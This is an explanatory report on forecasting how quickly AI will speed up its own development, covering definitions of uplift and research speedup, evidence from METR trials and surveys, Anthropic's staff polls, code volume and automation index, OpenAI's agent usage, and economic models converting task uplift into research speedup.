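# Forecasting how fast AI will speed up its own development, from successive model releases

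## What is being forecast, and from which measurements

AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones. Forecasters want to know how much this already speeds up AI development, how quickly the effect is growing, and when, if ever, AI will do most of the work. In the usual method, trend forecasting, they estimate how much each new model speeds up the people who build AI, fit a line through the estimates, and extend it to see when it reaches a level that represents some milestone.

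Most of the disagreement about how fast AI will speed up its own development comes from definitions. An engineer who writes code twice as fast does not make AI progress twice as fast, and "AI does most of the research" can refer to at least four milestones, which a company could reach years apart.

### How AI speeds up AI development

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, setting up machines and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and picking the next idea). Models help with both, but unevenly. Anthropic reports that Claude can find its own method for solving a vaguely stated engineering problem and matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but remains much weaker at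 choosing which goals are worth pursuing.

In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

An AI model can speed up AI development without making a scientific breakthrough. If it helps get stalled experiments running again two days sooner, their results come sooner, and over many such episodes the next model either arrives earlier or turns out better. That model can then do more of the work on its own successor, creating a feedback loop. Forecasters use "generation time" for how long one round of this loop takes, from a better model to the successor it helped build. A model's help raises capabilities only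 once that successor exists.

Most of the gain comes through software, meaning better ways to train and run a model on the same chips. The standard measure is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute (the amount of calculation the chips perform) needed to reach a given capability. If a new method matches last year's model with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that doubles its training compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute.

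*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) adds two feedback loops to the software one. In the first, AI designs better chips, and in the second, AI and robots build more of them. Measurements of how fast AI developers work capture neither loop, so a forecast based on those measurements is mainly about software.

### Measuring people and measuring models

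Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a person's or team's output per unit of time, so an uplift of 1x means no effect. In the crash example, uplift was between 8x and 12x, counting eight-hour days, but that was for a single job that happened to suit the model. Uplift across a whole week's work would be far lower.

The research speedup is the factor by which AI raises the overall pace of AI progress. It is usually smaller than the uplift on single tasks, because an engineer who finishes the code early still has to wait for the experiment to run and for a colleague to review the change. A forecaster who uses the task uplift as the research speedup will predict dates that are much too early.

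Some forecasters work with uplift minus one, the part of output that AI adds. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes in its simplest model that this quantity grows exponentially. A useless tool has an uplift of one, so subtracting one sets its contribution to zero. When uplift goes from 1.25x to 1.5x, it rises by only a fifth, but AI's contribution doubles from a quarter of a person's output to a half.

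Suppose uplift is 1.5x and uplift minus one doubles every six months. Uplift will be 2x after six months, 3x after a year and 5x after eighteen months. Uplift itself takes a year to double for the first time, from 1.5x to 3x. A quoted doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity is doubling and over which dates.

Two other common measurements describe the models themselves. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a model with a twelve-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person twelve hours, however long the model itself takes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known series of time horizons. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score for each model, which the research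 institute Epoch AI calculates from the model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Both measurements can be used to check claims about uplift, because a large and growing research speedup should eventually make scores rise faster.

Linear growth on the ECI scale corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. In the AI Futures Project's model, every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the group put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. On the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, 15 points correspond to about a tenfold increase in effective compute.

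### A faster trend and an accelerating one

Suppose that a capability score stands at 160 and would rise 15 points a year with no help from AI. Now let AI help, in one case with a research speedup that stays at 2x, and in another with a speedup of 2x in the first year, 3x in the second, 4x in the third and 5x in the fourth. (These speedups are invented to make the arithmetic easy.)

| End of year | No AI help | Constant 2x speedup | Growing speedup |
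|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 190 | 220 | 235 |
| 3 | 205 | 250 | 295 |
| 4 | 220 | 280 | 370 |

With the constant speedup, the score gains 30 points every year, so the line is straight and twice as steep as before. With the growing speedup, the yearly gain is 30, then 45, 60, and 75, so the line bends upward.

Davidson and colleagues also distinguish an initial speedup from acceleration, which they define as each increment of capability arriving more quickly than the last. If the increment is 15 points, a constant 2x speedup cuts the wait from twelve months to six, where it stays. With the growing speedup, the wait falls to six months, then four, then three, then less than two and a half.

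Both columns show 190 at the end of the first year, so a forecaster could not tell which of the two worlds this is from that year's speedup alone, however accurately it was measured. Forecasters need estimates from several successive models to see whether the speedup is growing, so they base their forecasts on series of releases.

The speedup doesn't have to grow, even if each new model helps with AI development more than the last. Davidson and colleagues explain that a feedback loop can exist without producing acceleration, because the remaining improvements may get harder to find as the research effort grows. Their example of a loop that did produce acceleration is the human population, where more people meant more farmers but also more new ideas about farming. Growing from 200 million to 400 million took about 1,100 years, while growing from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion took about 40. Even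 when a loop does produce acceleration, it lasts only until growth runs into some limit.

The example also assumes a known pace of progress without AI, which nobody can observe any more. If AI already speeds progress up by 1.2x, only 12.5 of the 15 points observed each year would have happened without it. The AI Futures Project used to treat the present pace as the pace of people working without AI, but stopped in its August 2026 update because it judged that AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

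### Four meanings of "AI-driven research dominates"

Most literally, AI speeding up its own development means that AI leads most research tasks. Anthropic tracks something close to this with an index of its own work, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that at AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require a system that finds the problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution with no human involvement. Anthropic reported none of its work at that level.

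Another meaning is that AI accounts for more than half the speed of progress, which happens when the research speedup passes 2x. If progress runs at *s* times the pace it would have without AI, removing AI would reduce the pace by a fraction 1 − 1/*s*. That fraction is a third at a speedup of 1.5x, a half at 2x and three quarters at 4x.

Dominance can also mean that AI could replace the human staff. Cunningham and colleagues define "R&D automatability" as AI making technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. A company might meet this standard and still keep its researchers because of regulation or habit.

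*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects several weaker and stronger versions of replacement. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra names three milestones for any sector. At "adequacy", machines can just barely keep producing without people. At "parity", the sector would slow down more if it lost its AI than if it lost all its humans. At "supremacy", removing the humans would raise productivity. The AI Futures Project forecasts the arrival of the automated coder, which amounts to parity for programming alone. At that point, the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, though the engineers could still be very valuable.

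The strongest claim about the dynamics is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. This restriction matters because the present trend depends on companies hiring more people and buying more chips every year. Whether progress could keep accelerating without that growth depends on how much a gain at each step of the feedback loop improves the next. Economists measure this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, so if 1% more research effort yields 0.4% more algorithmic improvement, the elasticity is 0.4.

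A company could easily have AI leading most of its tasks and meet none of the other tests. Suppose AI leads 60 of every 100 research tasks, but these are mostly short and together used to take 40% of the staff's time. Even if the AI finished them instantly, the other 60% of the work would take as long as before, so research could run at most 1.67 times as fast. That is less than 2x, so AI accounts for less than half the pace. People still choose the goals and judge the results, so the AI cannot replace them. If the company held its headcount and chip supply fixed, progress would slow, because a speedup stuck at 1.67x would not offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

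The other meanings are not successive stages either. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one better than people at every intellectual activity, could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

Cunningham and colleagues object to the word "unquestionably". Full automation need not bring acceleration if returns to research diminish fast enough or if something else, such as compute for experiments, limits progress. This seems right. Acceleration also need not require full automation, because their definition of self-sustaining acceleration keeps human labour constant but not necessarily at zero. In principle, progress could accelerate by itself while people still do work that no AI can do.

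### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

Writers use this phrase for several of these situations and often don't say which. A note for METR by two of the economics paper's authors sorts the usages. Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk use the phrase for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, which would cover much of what AI companies do today. Lambert, also on the note's list, reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that this has not happened yet. The press tends to use the phrase more as Anthropic does. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, defines it as AI improving itself "with little to no help from humans".

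Jack Clark, a co-author of the Anthropic piece, uses "recursive self-improvement" in both senses. Cunningham quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, an AI able to design its successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI companies. Technical papers also use looser terms, such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve". Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), who surveyed 1,250 of these papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, complain that such words are used for very different ambitions, from a model revising its own answer to a model conducting AI research. Cunningham and colleagues stopped using "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration instead. That is better, because a company can truthfully announce recursive self-improvement in Karpathy's sense when it is still far from achieving it in Anthropic's.

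### From measured uplift to a date

The forecast has four steps. The forecaster first estimates uplift from measurements of how much faster AI developers work with a given model, then converts it into a research speedup, allowing for the parts of research that don't get faster when individual tasks do. Repeating the estimate for successive models gives a trend with a doubling time. Extending that trend gives the date when the speedup is expected to reach a chosen threshold.

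Not every forecast takes all four. The simplest model of the AI Futures Project skips the conversion and uses the present value and doubling time of coding uplift to extrapolate to the level at which the group expects an automated coder. This is reasonable for a coding milestone, but forecasting a 2x research speedup requires the conversion, and forecasting self-sustaining acceleration also requires an estimate of the feedback's strength.

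## How much each new model has sped up AI developers' work

The most direct way to measure uplift is to choose at random which tasks developers can use AI on, then compare how long tasks take with and without it. METR has tried this twice. The first trial produced a fairly clear result, but for tools that are now long out of date. The second had problems because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

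Forecasters therefore depend on weaker evidence, such as developers' estimates of their own speed, the amount of code they produce, and models' results on research tasks. Most of this evidence comes from the AI companies. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said that information on the subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

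Any of these measurements may be off in the level of uplift, its growth from model to model, or both. In a simple exponential forecast, an error in the level shifts the predicted date by a fixed amount, while an error in the growth rate shifts it more the further ahead the forecast reaches.

### Two randomised trials

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects. Their tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84x. Yet the developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, as METR's Thomas Kwa recalls in a later note.

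The slowdown was measured with tools from the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it doesn't describe current ones. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured still matters, because METR knows of no other study that both asked developers how much AI sped them up and measured the effect for the same people on the same scale.

For the second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less. They therefore did about 1.22 (1/0.82) and 1.04 times as much work per hour, respectively, which is the source of the 1.04x to 1.2x range that forecasters quote. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%, while the interval for the returning developers also includes a time saving of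 up to 38%, or an uplift of 1.6x.

METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work by hand, and METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged some. Among developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, and another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

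An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to an hour each, so the list takes 50 hours without AI and 34 with it, an uplift of 1.47x. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks that AI speeds up, METR would measure 40 hours against 32, or 1.25x. If the developer holds back all four, METR would measure no uplift.

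The same selection hides growth in the speedup, because as models improve, developers find more tasks unpleasant to do by hand, and more of those tasks are missing from the data. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The trial also had trouble measuring time, since developers who leave an agent running while they work on something else can't easily say how long the first task took.

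### Asking developers

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. The survey asked separately about speed (how much longer their tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful work they produced with it). The median answer for speed was 3x. Three differently worded questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x.

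Uplift measured by speed differs from uplift measured by value because people use AI for things they would otherwise not have bothered to do. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, which the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years. That is an enormous uplift in speed, but nobody was going to spend four years on the fixes, so they were presumably worth much less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Value is the better measure for forecasting, although respondents find it harder to judge.

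Even the lower figures are questionable, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may well have been more willing to answer. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both were exaggerating.

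As evidence of growth, the survey is weaker still. The median respondent put uplift at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. But the same people gave all three answers in one sitting, so the series records what they believe about the trend. (Oddly enough, they seem to expect a slowdown. On their figures AI's added contribution more than tripled in the past year, from 0.3 to 1, and will grow by only half in the next.)

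Transcripts offer a check that depends less on memory. METR (2026) used transcripts from seven METR technical staff to estimate how much time Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saved them in January 2026. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. They cover only tasks on which people chose to use the agent, so METR treats them as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

### Anthropic's staff surveys

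Forecasters have described Anthropic's internal surveys as showing a rise from about 1.25x to about 4x in seven months. The 4x figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees across the research teams. According to Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

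Other accounts date the result to April and call it a geometric mean. They are almost certainly describing the same poll, because Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's tests and risks) in April, and METR notes that this card reports a Slack poll of 130 people. The two averages need not conflict. A geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* answers, is close to the median when the answers are spread evenly in ratio terms, with about as many people at 2x as at 8x.

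The 1.25x is harder to trace to a survey. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025, seven months before March 2026. But *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, an interactive summary of that survey, gives a self-reported gain of 50%, or 1.5x, up from 20% a year earlier. The surveys that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, too few to show reliably how the speedup changed between August and March. It seems best to treat the series as two points, about 1.5x in August 2025 and about 4x in March 2026, from groups of similar size but slightly different make-up.

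If a forecaster measures AI's contribution as the speedup minus one, the estimated growth depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 1.25x to 4x increases the contribution from 0.25 to 3, a factor of twelve, while a rise from 1.5x to 4x increases it from 0.5 to 3, a factor of six. Lowering the 2025 estimate from 1.5x to 1.25x, a difference surely within the error of such surveys, therefore doubles the apparent growth.

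Exaggeration cancels out if staff overstate AI's contribution by the same proportion each time. But if they overstate their whole uplift by a quarter each time, true uplift would be 1.2x in 2025 and 3.2x in 2026, and AI's contribution would have grown elevenfold, from 0.2 to 2.2, rather than sixfold. Constant exaggeration of this kind makes growth look slower than it is. Exaggeration that increases with each release would make growth look faster, and excitement about an unusually strong new model could easily cause that.

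Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current AI-assisted tasks would take by hand, which inflates the answer as the 800 fixes would. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers models up to Opus 4.6, also says that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. The 4x looks more like the 3x that METR's respondents gave for speed than the 1.4x to 2x they gave for value, and it probably measures something closer to speed.

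### Counting code

Records of merged code, which is code accepted into a company's main codebase, don't depend on anyone's opinion. At Anthropic, the amount each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the old baseline in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

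Claude's share of the merged code also rose, from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. (Anthropic's leaders have quoted a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.) The share is a poor guide to uplift, because an engineer who dictated every line to Claude would reach 100% and might save no time. The share also cannot rise above 100%, however much faster the work becomes.

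Code volume has no ceiling, but Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One reason is that AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Kwa uses a central value of 1.83x, which he calls sketchy, to adjust the eightfold increase down to about 4.4x.

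Another reason is that people now produce code they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing all of a project's statistics for one check and building a tool that draws the dependencies between tasks in a project. Anthropic calculates its average by dividing by everyone who has contributed in the past twelve months, so changes in who writes code could also distort it, though Kwa doubts that this matters much.

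Wordiness probably affects the level of code volume more than its recent growth. Claude already wrote most of the code when volume was 2.5 times the baseline, and Kwa's impression is that Mythos isn't much wordier than the Opus models before it, so most of the later rise must have another cause. Code of little use is a more serious problem for measuring growth, because people produce more of it as code gets easier to write.

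After allowing for these problems and for the part of the job that isn't coding, Kwa estimates that coding agents alone raise an Anthropic researcher's output about 2.5x. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. His estimate is for a person's output, and how much that speeds up research also depends on the other limits on research.

### Giving each model the same test

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it, and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3x speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

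The growth here is more trustworthy than in any survey, since the task stays the same and the score is based on measured running time. But the 52x is how much faster the finished program runs, not how much time a developer saves, so it isn't an uplift. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test also has a fixed goal and an unambiguous score, which suits current models well and leaves out the decisions they handle worst.

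To test those decisions, Anthropic searched its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 for moments when the researcher had set off in an unproductive direction. For each of the 129 moments it found, it showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better step. It preferred the step proposed by Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one proposed by Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

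The 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than the people it works with, because that test used only moments where the researcher had made a mistake. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The comparison between models is fairer because they were all tested on the same moments. Still, if each moment counts as an independent trial, chance could move each percentage by eight or nine points either way, and the judge may score reasoning higher when it resembles its own.

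Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds in everyday use. On the most open-ended coding tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, again with a Claude model as the judge. The tasks vary because engineers choose them, and they choose ones they expect to go well, which raises the success rate. If they give Claude harder tasks as the models improve, the rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability.

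### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's index measures how much of the work Claude does, using a scale that Epoch AI introduced in June 2026. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up about 1,000 American jobs.) At level 1, AI is occasionally convenient for looking something up or polishing a text. At level 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs the work and reviews everything. Levels 3, 4 and 5 are called collaborating, leading and autonomous. Epoch AI describes its ratings as "quite subjective".

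For its version, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are the most detailed. Claude then studied how the company carries out each kind of task and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

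Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, by which time more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* gives 1% for March, which would mean that almost the whole rise happened in five months.

Such a steep rise doesn't require an equally steep rise in ability. Suppose that a rater gives level 4 to any task of which Claude can complete at least 70% on its own, and that in February Claude's portion ranges evenly from 40% to just under 70% across the tasks, so none qualifies. If Claude then improves by eight percentage points on every task, the range becomes 48% to just under 78%, and about 27% of the tasks qualify. (The 70% cut-off is invented, since the real scale's only threshold is "most" of a task.) A count of tasks above a threshold can jump when many tasks are just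 below it, then grow more slowly when the remaining tasks are far below it.

The choice of rater matters for the same reason. A lenient rater would lift borderline tasks from level 3 to level 4. There were probably many of these by August and fewer in February, so leniency would exaggerate the index's growth as well as its value. The tasks may also favour Claude, because staff in July 2026 had already taken on work that only made sense with its help. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Anthropic believes other companies could reproduce the index and have third parties validate it. Having outside raters score a sample of the same tasks would be a good start.

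Even if every task were rated perfectly, the index would not measure how much Claude speeds up work. Claude may finish a level 4 task in a tenth of the time, or the task may take as long as before, with a person supervising. But Anthropic plans to publish the figure regularly, and later values should show whether the jump came mostly from tasks crossing a threshold at about the same time.

### OpenAI's research tasks

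OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a minimum success rate or limit how often a person may step in.

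In the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and these tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. OpenAI has good grounds for claiming that it has a useful assistant, but the figures don't show that it has an intern that can work unsupervised for a few days.

OpenAI also reports that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July 2026 in several bands of difficulty, based on how long a person would need for the task. Without this grouping, a shift towards easier work would look like improvement. But researchers may also have learned which four-hour tasks suit an agent, which would raise success rates within a band. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions the classifier couldn't judge. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, leaving out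 those sessions makes the agents look more successful than they are.

Use of the agents grew much faster than any plausible uplift. Before June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, had gone from modest model use at the start of the year to more than $600 a day, at the prices outside customers pay. For the top tenth of users, the figure exceeded $7,000 a day.

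These figures all measure input. An agent that spends a night on a hopeless idea adds as much running time as one that fixes a training run, so a ratio of 3.1 does not mean that OpenAI has quadrupled its research staff. The number of experiments per active experimenter is a closer measure of output, and in August it was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown significantly, and more chips would allow more experiments even without agents.

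OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise by less than these numbers. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what its agents wrote, and people still judged which ideas to pursue. Still, one small piece of evidence suggests that daily work has changed. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall in 2026, and one stopped holding them.

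### The series compared

METR's survey and Anthropic's poll give estimates of individual uplift for early 2026 that range from 1.4x to 4x. For uplift in the value of work, the lower half of that range seems more likely, given how badly people have judged their own speed. The evidence on how uplift has grown is weaker than the number of data series suggests, because several of the series don't measure uplift, and the surveys that do have few data points or rely on memory.

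| Series | First value | Last value | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's randomised trials | 0.84x (early 2025) | 1.04x for new and 1.22x for returning developers (trial begun August 2025) | Tasks and people with most to gain are missing, which lowers both level and growth |
| METR's survey, value of work | 1.3x (March 2025, from memory) | 2x (March 2026) | Self-report, with both answers given in one sitting |
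| Anthropic's staff surveys | About 1.5x (August 2025) | About 4x (March 2026) | Self-report, and growth depends heavily on the first value |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, against 2021–2024 | 2.5x (late 2025) | 8x (second quarter of 2026) | Volume counts as output |
| Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May 2026) | Share of authorship is not time saved |
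| Training-code task | About 3x (Claude Opus 4, May 2025) | About 52x (Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026) | Narrow task that suits models; not an uplift |
| Next-step comparison | 51% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 64% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Moments chosen where the human went wrong; Claude is the judge |
| R&D Automation Index, work that Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) | Claude rates Claude, and many tasks may cross the threshold together |
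| OpenAI's agent-workdays per human workday | Below 1 (before June 2026) | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) | Running time is an input |

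## From faster tasks to faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024, but in April Anthropic judged that AI was still well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. Researchers do more than write code, and research needs chips as well as people, so a forecaster has to account for both when estimating a research speedup from a measured uplift.

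According to *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025), the gain from AI in any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In AI research, most of the disagreement is about the bottlenecks.

### From code to a researcher's output

Kwa worked out what eight times as much code implies for the total output of one researcher. He assumed that researchers used to spend about half their time coding, and that AI gives no help with the other half, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. He then combined the two kinds of work with a Cobb-Douglas function, the economist's usual formula for output that depends on several inputs. Output equals the quantity of code raised to the power β, multiplied by the quantity of other work raised to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time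 that went on coding before AI. If the other work stays constant and the quantity of code grows by a factor *M*, the researcher's uplift is

*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x.

Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives a lower figure. If a ten-hour project consists of five hours of coding and five of other work, making coding eight times as fast cuts the coding to 37.5 minutes and the whole project to 5.625 hours. That is an uplift of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8x. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take five hours, so uplift could never exceed 2x.

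The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about extra code. Under Amdahl's law, every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so surplus code is useless, whereas under Cobb-Douglas it can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For instance, a researcher who can get code quickly might test twenty settings instead of thinking hard about which two to try.

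Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is 0 when the inputs cannot replace each other at all, 1 under Cobb-Douglas, and higher when replacement is easier. If *g* is the factor by which AI speeds up an hour of coding, the general formula is

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

This is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula for a researcher who divides their time sensibly. When σ is 0, it reduces to Amdahl's law, and as σ approaches 1, it becomes *g*^β.

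### Code produced and coding speed

The formula uses *g*, the speed of coding, but Anthropic reported *M*, the amount of code produced. The two can differ greatly because people change how they spend their time when coding gets faster. In the ten-hour project, coding is eight times as fast, but the researcher finishes only 1.8 times as many projects and so produces 1.8 times as much code. In general, *M* = *g*^σ/*U*^(σ−1), and *M* equals *g* only under Cobb-Douglas.

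The table gives uplift for both interpretations of "8x", with β set to 0.5. Kwa calculated the two columns on the right, and the coding speed column follows from the formula.

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if people produce 8 times as much code | Share of time they then spend coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78x | Impossible | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18x | 2.75x | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83x | 2.83x | 50% |
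| 2 | 4.50x | 2.91x | 83% |

Under Amdahl's law, people who used to spend half their time coding could at most double the amount of code they produce. An eightfold increase therefore rules out the law, provided the new code is as useful as the old. Kwa thinks σ is at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend less than 17% of their time coding and code more than 23 times as fast as before.

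Uplift hardly changes with σ in the column for code produced. If σ is low, coding must have become enormously faster for people to produce eight times as much code while spending little time on it, and they spend the time saved on other work. If σ is high, coding is only about five times as fast, and people now do little else. These two effects almost cancel when *M* is near 7.4, and Anthropic's figure is close enough to that for σ to matter little.

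The share of time spent coding, β, matters much more. Eight times as much code gives an uplift of 1.9x if β is 0.3 and 4.3x if β is 0.7. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable.

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. When Kwa allowed for this, his uplift estimate fell from 2.8x to between 2.3x and 2.7x. When he also assumed that AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same job, it fell to between 1.8x and 2.1x. His colleague Nate Rush thinks the real increase in code could be closer to 2.5 times, after excluding wordiness and low-value code. Kwa's formula converts that to an uplift of 1.6x. However, a 1.3x speedup on everything except coding would raise the original 2.8x to 3.2x.

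All of this assumes that researchers divide their time in whatever way most advances their research. People who write more code because it has become fun will raise *M* without doing any more research.

### From researchers to research

Even if AI makes every researcher four times as productive, as the median respondent to Anthropic's March 2026 poll estimated, the company still has the same number of chips for experiments. If labour and compute combine by a Cobb-Douglas function in which labour has a weight of one third, research goes 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, times as fast. To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers eight times as productive.

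The one-third figure comes from how AI companies split their spending between staff and compute. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on staff and $2 billion on compute. If it has divided its budget to maximize progress, an extra dollar buys as much progress in either place. Increasing compute by 1% costs twice as much as increasing labour by 1%, so it should also yield twice as much progress. Compute's weight is then two thirds and labour's is one third, the same as their shares of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues give the formal proof, which also requires that doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

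Staff costs made up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing the models examined in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of AI companies' research spending, and use 67%. Labour takes a much larger share of ordinary R&D spending, about 70%, so *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 across all fields.

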